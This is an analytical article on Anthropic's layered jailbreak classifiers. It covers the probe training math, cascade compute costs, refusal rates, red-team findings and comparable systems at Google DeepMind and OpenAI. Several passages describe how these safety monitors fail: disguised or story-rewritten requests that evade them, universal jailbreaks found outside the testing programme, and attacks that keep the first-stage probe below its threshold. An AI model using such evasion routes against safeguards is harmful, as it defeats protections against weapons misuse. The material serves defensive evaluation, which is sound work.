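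Anthropic replaced the two guards with one exchange classifier. It judges the prompt first, then reads the reply in batches of tokens along with the prompt. The researchers didn't need a new training method, because their existing prompt classifier worked well on exchanges. However, a model the size of Haiku now read the replies instead of a smaller one, which increased the compute needed by half.

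To reduce the cost, they built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. Claude Haiku 4.5 provided the second stage, and a model about a third of its size provided the first, which forwarded about 10% of traffic. Measured against the cost of the second-stage classifier, the total was

1/3 + 10% × 1 = 0.43.

The first stage accounted for 77% of that total, so Anthropic needed a first stage that used less compute to make large further savings. The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but updating the second-stage classifier alone cut compute threefold.

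### How Anthropic trains its probe

At each token, the linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reads the activations from every layer as one long vector. Its output before the sigmoid is called a logit.

The first is smoothing. The training software averages the logits of the latest 16 tokens:

smoothed logit at token *t* = (logit at *t* + logit at *t* − 1 + … + logit at *t* − 15) / 16.

In operation, the system uses an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

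The second addition deals with the training labels, which apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless words and end differently. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on those shared words, because half of the examples containing them are labelled harmful. Anthropic instead gives each position a weight that rises steeply with its smoothed logit:

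weight at *t* = exp(smoothed logit at *t*) / sum of exp(smoothed logit) over all positions.

Suppose an exchange had only three positions:

| Position | Smoothed logit | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | −3 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Middle | −1 | 0.27 | 4.7% |
| End | 2 | 0.88 | 94.6% |

The loss at each position is −log(score) if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − score) if it is harmless. The weights change the total as follows:

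| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| Harmless | 0.83 | 2.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe receives almost no penalty for its low scores before the harm appears, but if it is harmless, the high score at the end is penalised more than twice as heavily as before. This suits a streaming check, where one false alarm stops the rest of the reply.

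The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break Anthropic's defences. These attempts were not in the training data. Every classifier was set to flag 0.1% of the real chatbot conversations in the WildChat dataset. The probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, which was better than the smaller external classifier and almost as good as Haiku 4.5. Removing the smoothing, the weighting or some of the layers made the probe perform worse. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

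In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trace such false alarms partly to the weighting, which can let a few technical terms decide the verdict. Their team includes Cunningham and others from Anthropic. During training, their version averages the eight highest smoothed logits, so several passages have to support a verdict. It also penalises uneven scores in harmless exchanges. At a 1% false positive rate, their probe's detection rate was 36% higher than strong streaming baselines achieved. On general high-stakes conversations, the gain over Anthropic's earlier design was much smaller, at 0.3 to 1.1 points of log-scale AUROC. The experiments tested probes alone, on open models, so they don't show how much a full cascade would improve.

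### Why the two scores complement each other

In Anthropic's final system, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the software combines their logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

Suppose the system blocks exchanges with a final score above 0, and the probe has forwarded these two:

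| Exchange | Probe logit | Classifier logit | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vaccine question that names a dangerous virus | 2 | −5 | −1.15 | Allowed |
| A disguised request for a weapon | 4 | −1 | 1.75 | Blocked |

If the classifier had made the final decision alone, it would have allowed the disguised request.

Combining scores helps most when the two checks make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how each classifier ranked the red-team exchanges. The probe's rankings matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than the smaller external classifier's did. All three learned from the same kind of examples, so the training data alone can't explain the difference.

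A likely reason is that the two external classifiers work in much the same way. Both are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned to judge text, so a disguise that misleads one may well mislead the other. The probe uses activations from the model that is answering, which has to make some sense of a disguised request to give a useful answer. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the probe is also a much simpler classifier and was trained on graded labels from a classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison also covers scores on all the exchanges, so it doesn't directly measure how often two classifiers miss the same attack.

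Averaging the probe's logit with Haiku's gave the lowest attack success rate of the combinations tested. It beat the pair of external classifiers, which needs more computation. The researchers chose the best weights using the test data, which can inflate the result, but equal weights worked almost as well.

Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, also argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. That may be true for this probe, but it isn't safe to assume for others, because the monitors that read activations in Karne's test missed most of the indirectly worded requests that Gemma answered.

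The combined score also doesn't help against an attack that keeps the first-stage probe's score below the threshold, because the external classifier then never runs on the exchange.

### The four systems compared

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each version and try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

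| System | Main model | Relative cost | Vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
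| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The computation figures, including the 3.5, are relative to the oldest system and are not percentages of the main model's computation. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

The compute formula accounts for the eightfold saving between the last two rows. Both systems use a second stage built from Haiku 4.5. The older cascade uses 0.43 times as much compute as running that stage on all traffic. The newer one forwards about 5.5% of traffic and its first stage adds almost no compute, so its figure is about 0.055, which is lower by a factor of 7.9.

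On the test data, a similar cascade outperformed the Haiku classifier at a hundredth of the cost. Forwarding 5.5% of real traffic cuts the cost by a factor of about 18, so the estimated saving can depend heavily on how much suspicious-looking text a test set contains.

#### Two figures for the old refusal rate

Cunningham and colleagues give the older system's refusal rate as 0.38% in one place and 0.073% in another. These figures come from different systems and measurements.

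The 0.38% is the increase in refusals with Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers, compared with the same model without them, in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is 19 conversations, and Anthropic reported that the increase wasn't statistically significant.

The 0.073% comes from a later implementation of the same two-classifier design. This implementation covers more kinds of weapon, protects a different model, and uses thresholds set to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat. The researchers measured the 0.073% on real traffic in the first week after deployment.

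The choice of baseline changes how large the improvement looks. Anthropic advertises an 87% reduction, which compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38%. Compared with 0.073%, the reduction is only 32%. On a million daily requests, that would mean about 500 refusals instead of 730. The final rate is also higher than the rates for the two intermediate systems, so the probe made the check use much less compute but didn't make it refuse less than the cascade it replaced.

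The false positive rate also depends on the scope of the policy. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the broader weapons policy, the rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

#### How strong is the red-team evidence?

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. This is good evidence that breaking the system takes considerable effort, but weaker evidence that it is more robust than its predecessors.

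At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. Even if that rate were known exactly, chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. It is also uncertain whether the single exchange classifier halved the rate, because that estimate is based on only two vulnerabilities.

Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading rubrics, and changed the rewards to favour universal jailbreaks. The protected models differed too, and a newer main model may refuse attacks that an older one would answer. Cunningham and colleagues think changing the model had little effect, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

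A paid programme can also miss jailbreaks that determined specialists would find. No participant found a jailbreak that got the third system to answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Yet experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

All four results come from one company and concern one group of harms. Information about weapons is fairly specialised, so a classifier can often separate it from everyday traffic. Harassment or fraud may be harder to separate from ordinary messages, so refusal rates could be much higher.

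The software around the classifiers can also fail. During Anthropic's first red-team programme, a bug let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the reply classifier had flagged harmful text. Testing each classifier separately would not have revealed this bug.

### Checking the probe's cost

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the cost of a probe with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. By the two-operations rule, a linear probe on all layers has a cost per token of

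2 × number of layers × activations per layer.

The paper's estimate uses 46 layers and 4,096 activations, which gives about 377,000 operations. But the model's configuration, as reproduced on Hugging Face, lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376, as does Ji (2025) in *Gemma explained*. The configuration of the older Gemma 2 27B lists 46 layers, so the estimate may mix up the two versions.

| | Dimensions in the paper | Published configuration |
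|---|---|---|
| Layers | 46 | 62 |
| Activations per layer | 4,096 | 5,376 |
| Probe operations per token | 377,000 | 667,000 |
| Operations for a 4-billion-parameter classifier | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Ratio | 21,000 | 12,000 |

The classifier's figure is also rounded. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3.21 billion parameters for the 4B model outside its embeddings and vision encoder, plus 675 million embedding parameters. Counting only the 3.21 billion gives 6.4 billion operations and a ratio of about 9,600. This lower ratio may be more accurate, because a classifier with only a few possible answers needs little of the computation associated with a large vocabulary.

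The corrected probe needs nearly twice as much computation as the paper estimates, but this adds almost nothing to the cascade's total. If the probe forwards 5.5% of tokens to a 4-billion-parameter classifier, the classifier needs an average of 440 million operations per token of traffic. The probe adds about 0.15% to that. To reduce the total further, developers would have to forward less traffic or use a second stage that needs less computation.

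### Tests and deployments elsewhere

Google DeepMind tested a similar combination for requests about cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues paired their sliding-window probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they instructed to classify the prompt. Their cascade sets two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the higher one, and sends only the rest to Flash.

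The researchers compared the methods using a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe scored 2.64% and Flash scored 2.04%. When the cascade sent about 8% of the prompts to Flash, its error was lower than either one's alone. At another setting, it still had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to Flash beyond the best point raised the error, because the probe was right about some cases that Flash got wrong.

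These gains are uncertain because most of the confidence intervals overlap. But the result extends the evidence for cascades to a second company and another kind of harm. Google's second stage was also a general-purpose model with no special training as a guard. The combination still isn't a reliable defence against attackers who adapt. The selected probe missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten as stories, and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

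Cunningham and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI also uses two stages. In its system for biology, a fast classifier first identifies whether the text is about biology, and a check that takes more compute runs only when needed. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter may be harder to evade with an innocent-sounding question, but it also sends ordinary biology homework to the second stage.

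Anthropic has since applied its classifiers more widely. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* traces the safety filters on Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, to the two Constitutional Classifiers papers. According to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, the filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's capabilities. When a filter flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user receives a notice. Users therefore get a weaker answer after a false alarm, whereas the earlier systems would have given them none.

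Anthropic set these filters cautiously and estimated that they would redirect fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate for Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many requests and the filters cover more subjects. Anthropic says it chose a larger safety margin for Fable 5 than for other models. It uses the classifiers alongside access controls, refusal training and offline monitoring, which can catch some misuse that a live check misses.

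Anthropic relaxed the cautious settings because of the false alarms they caused. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% while continuing to bar work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, still lists additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.
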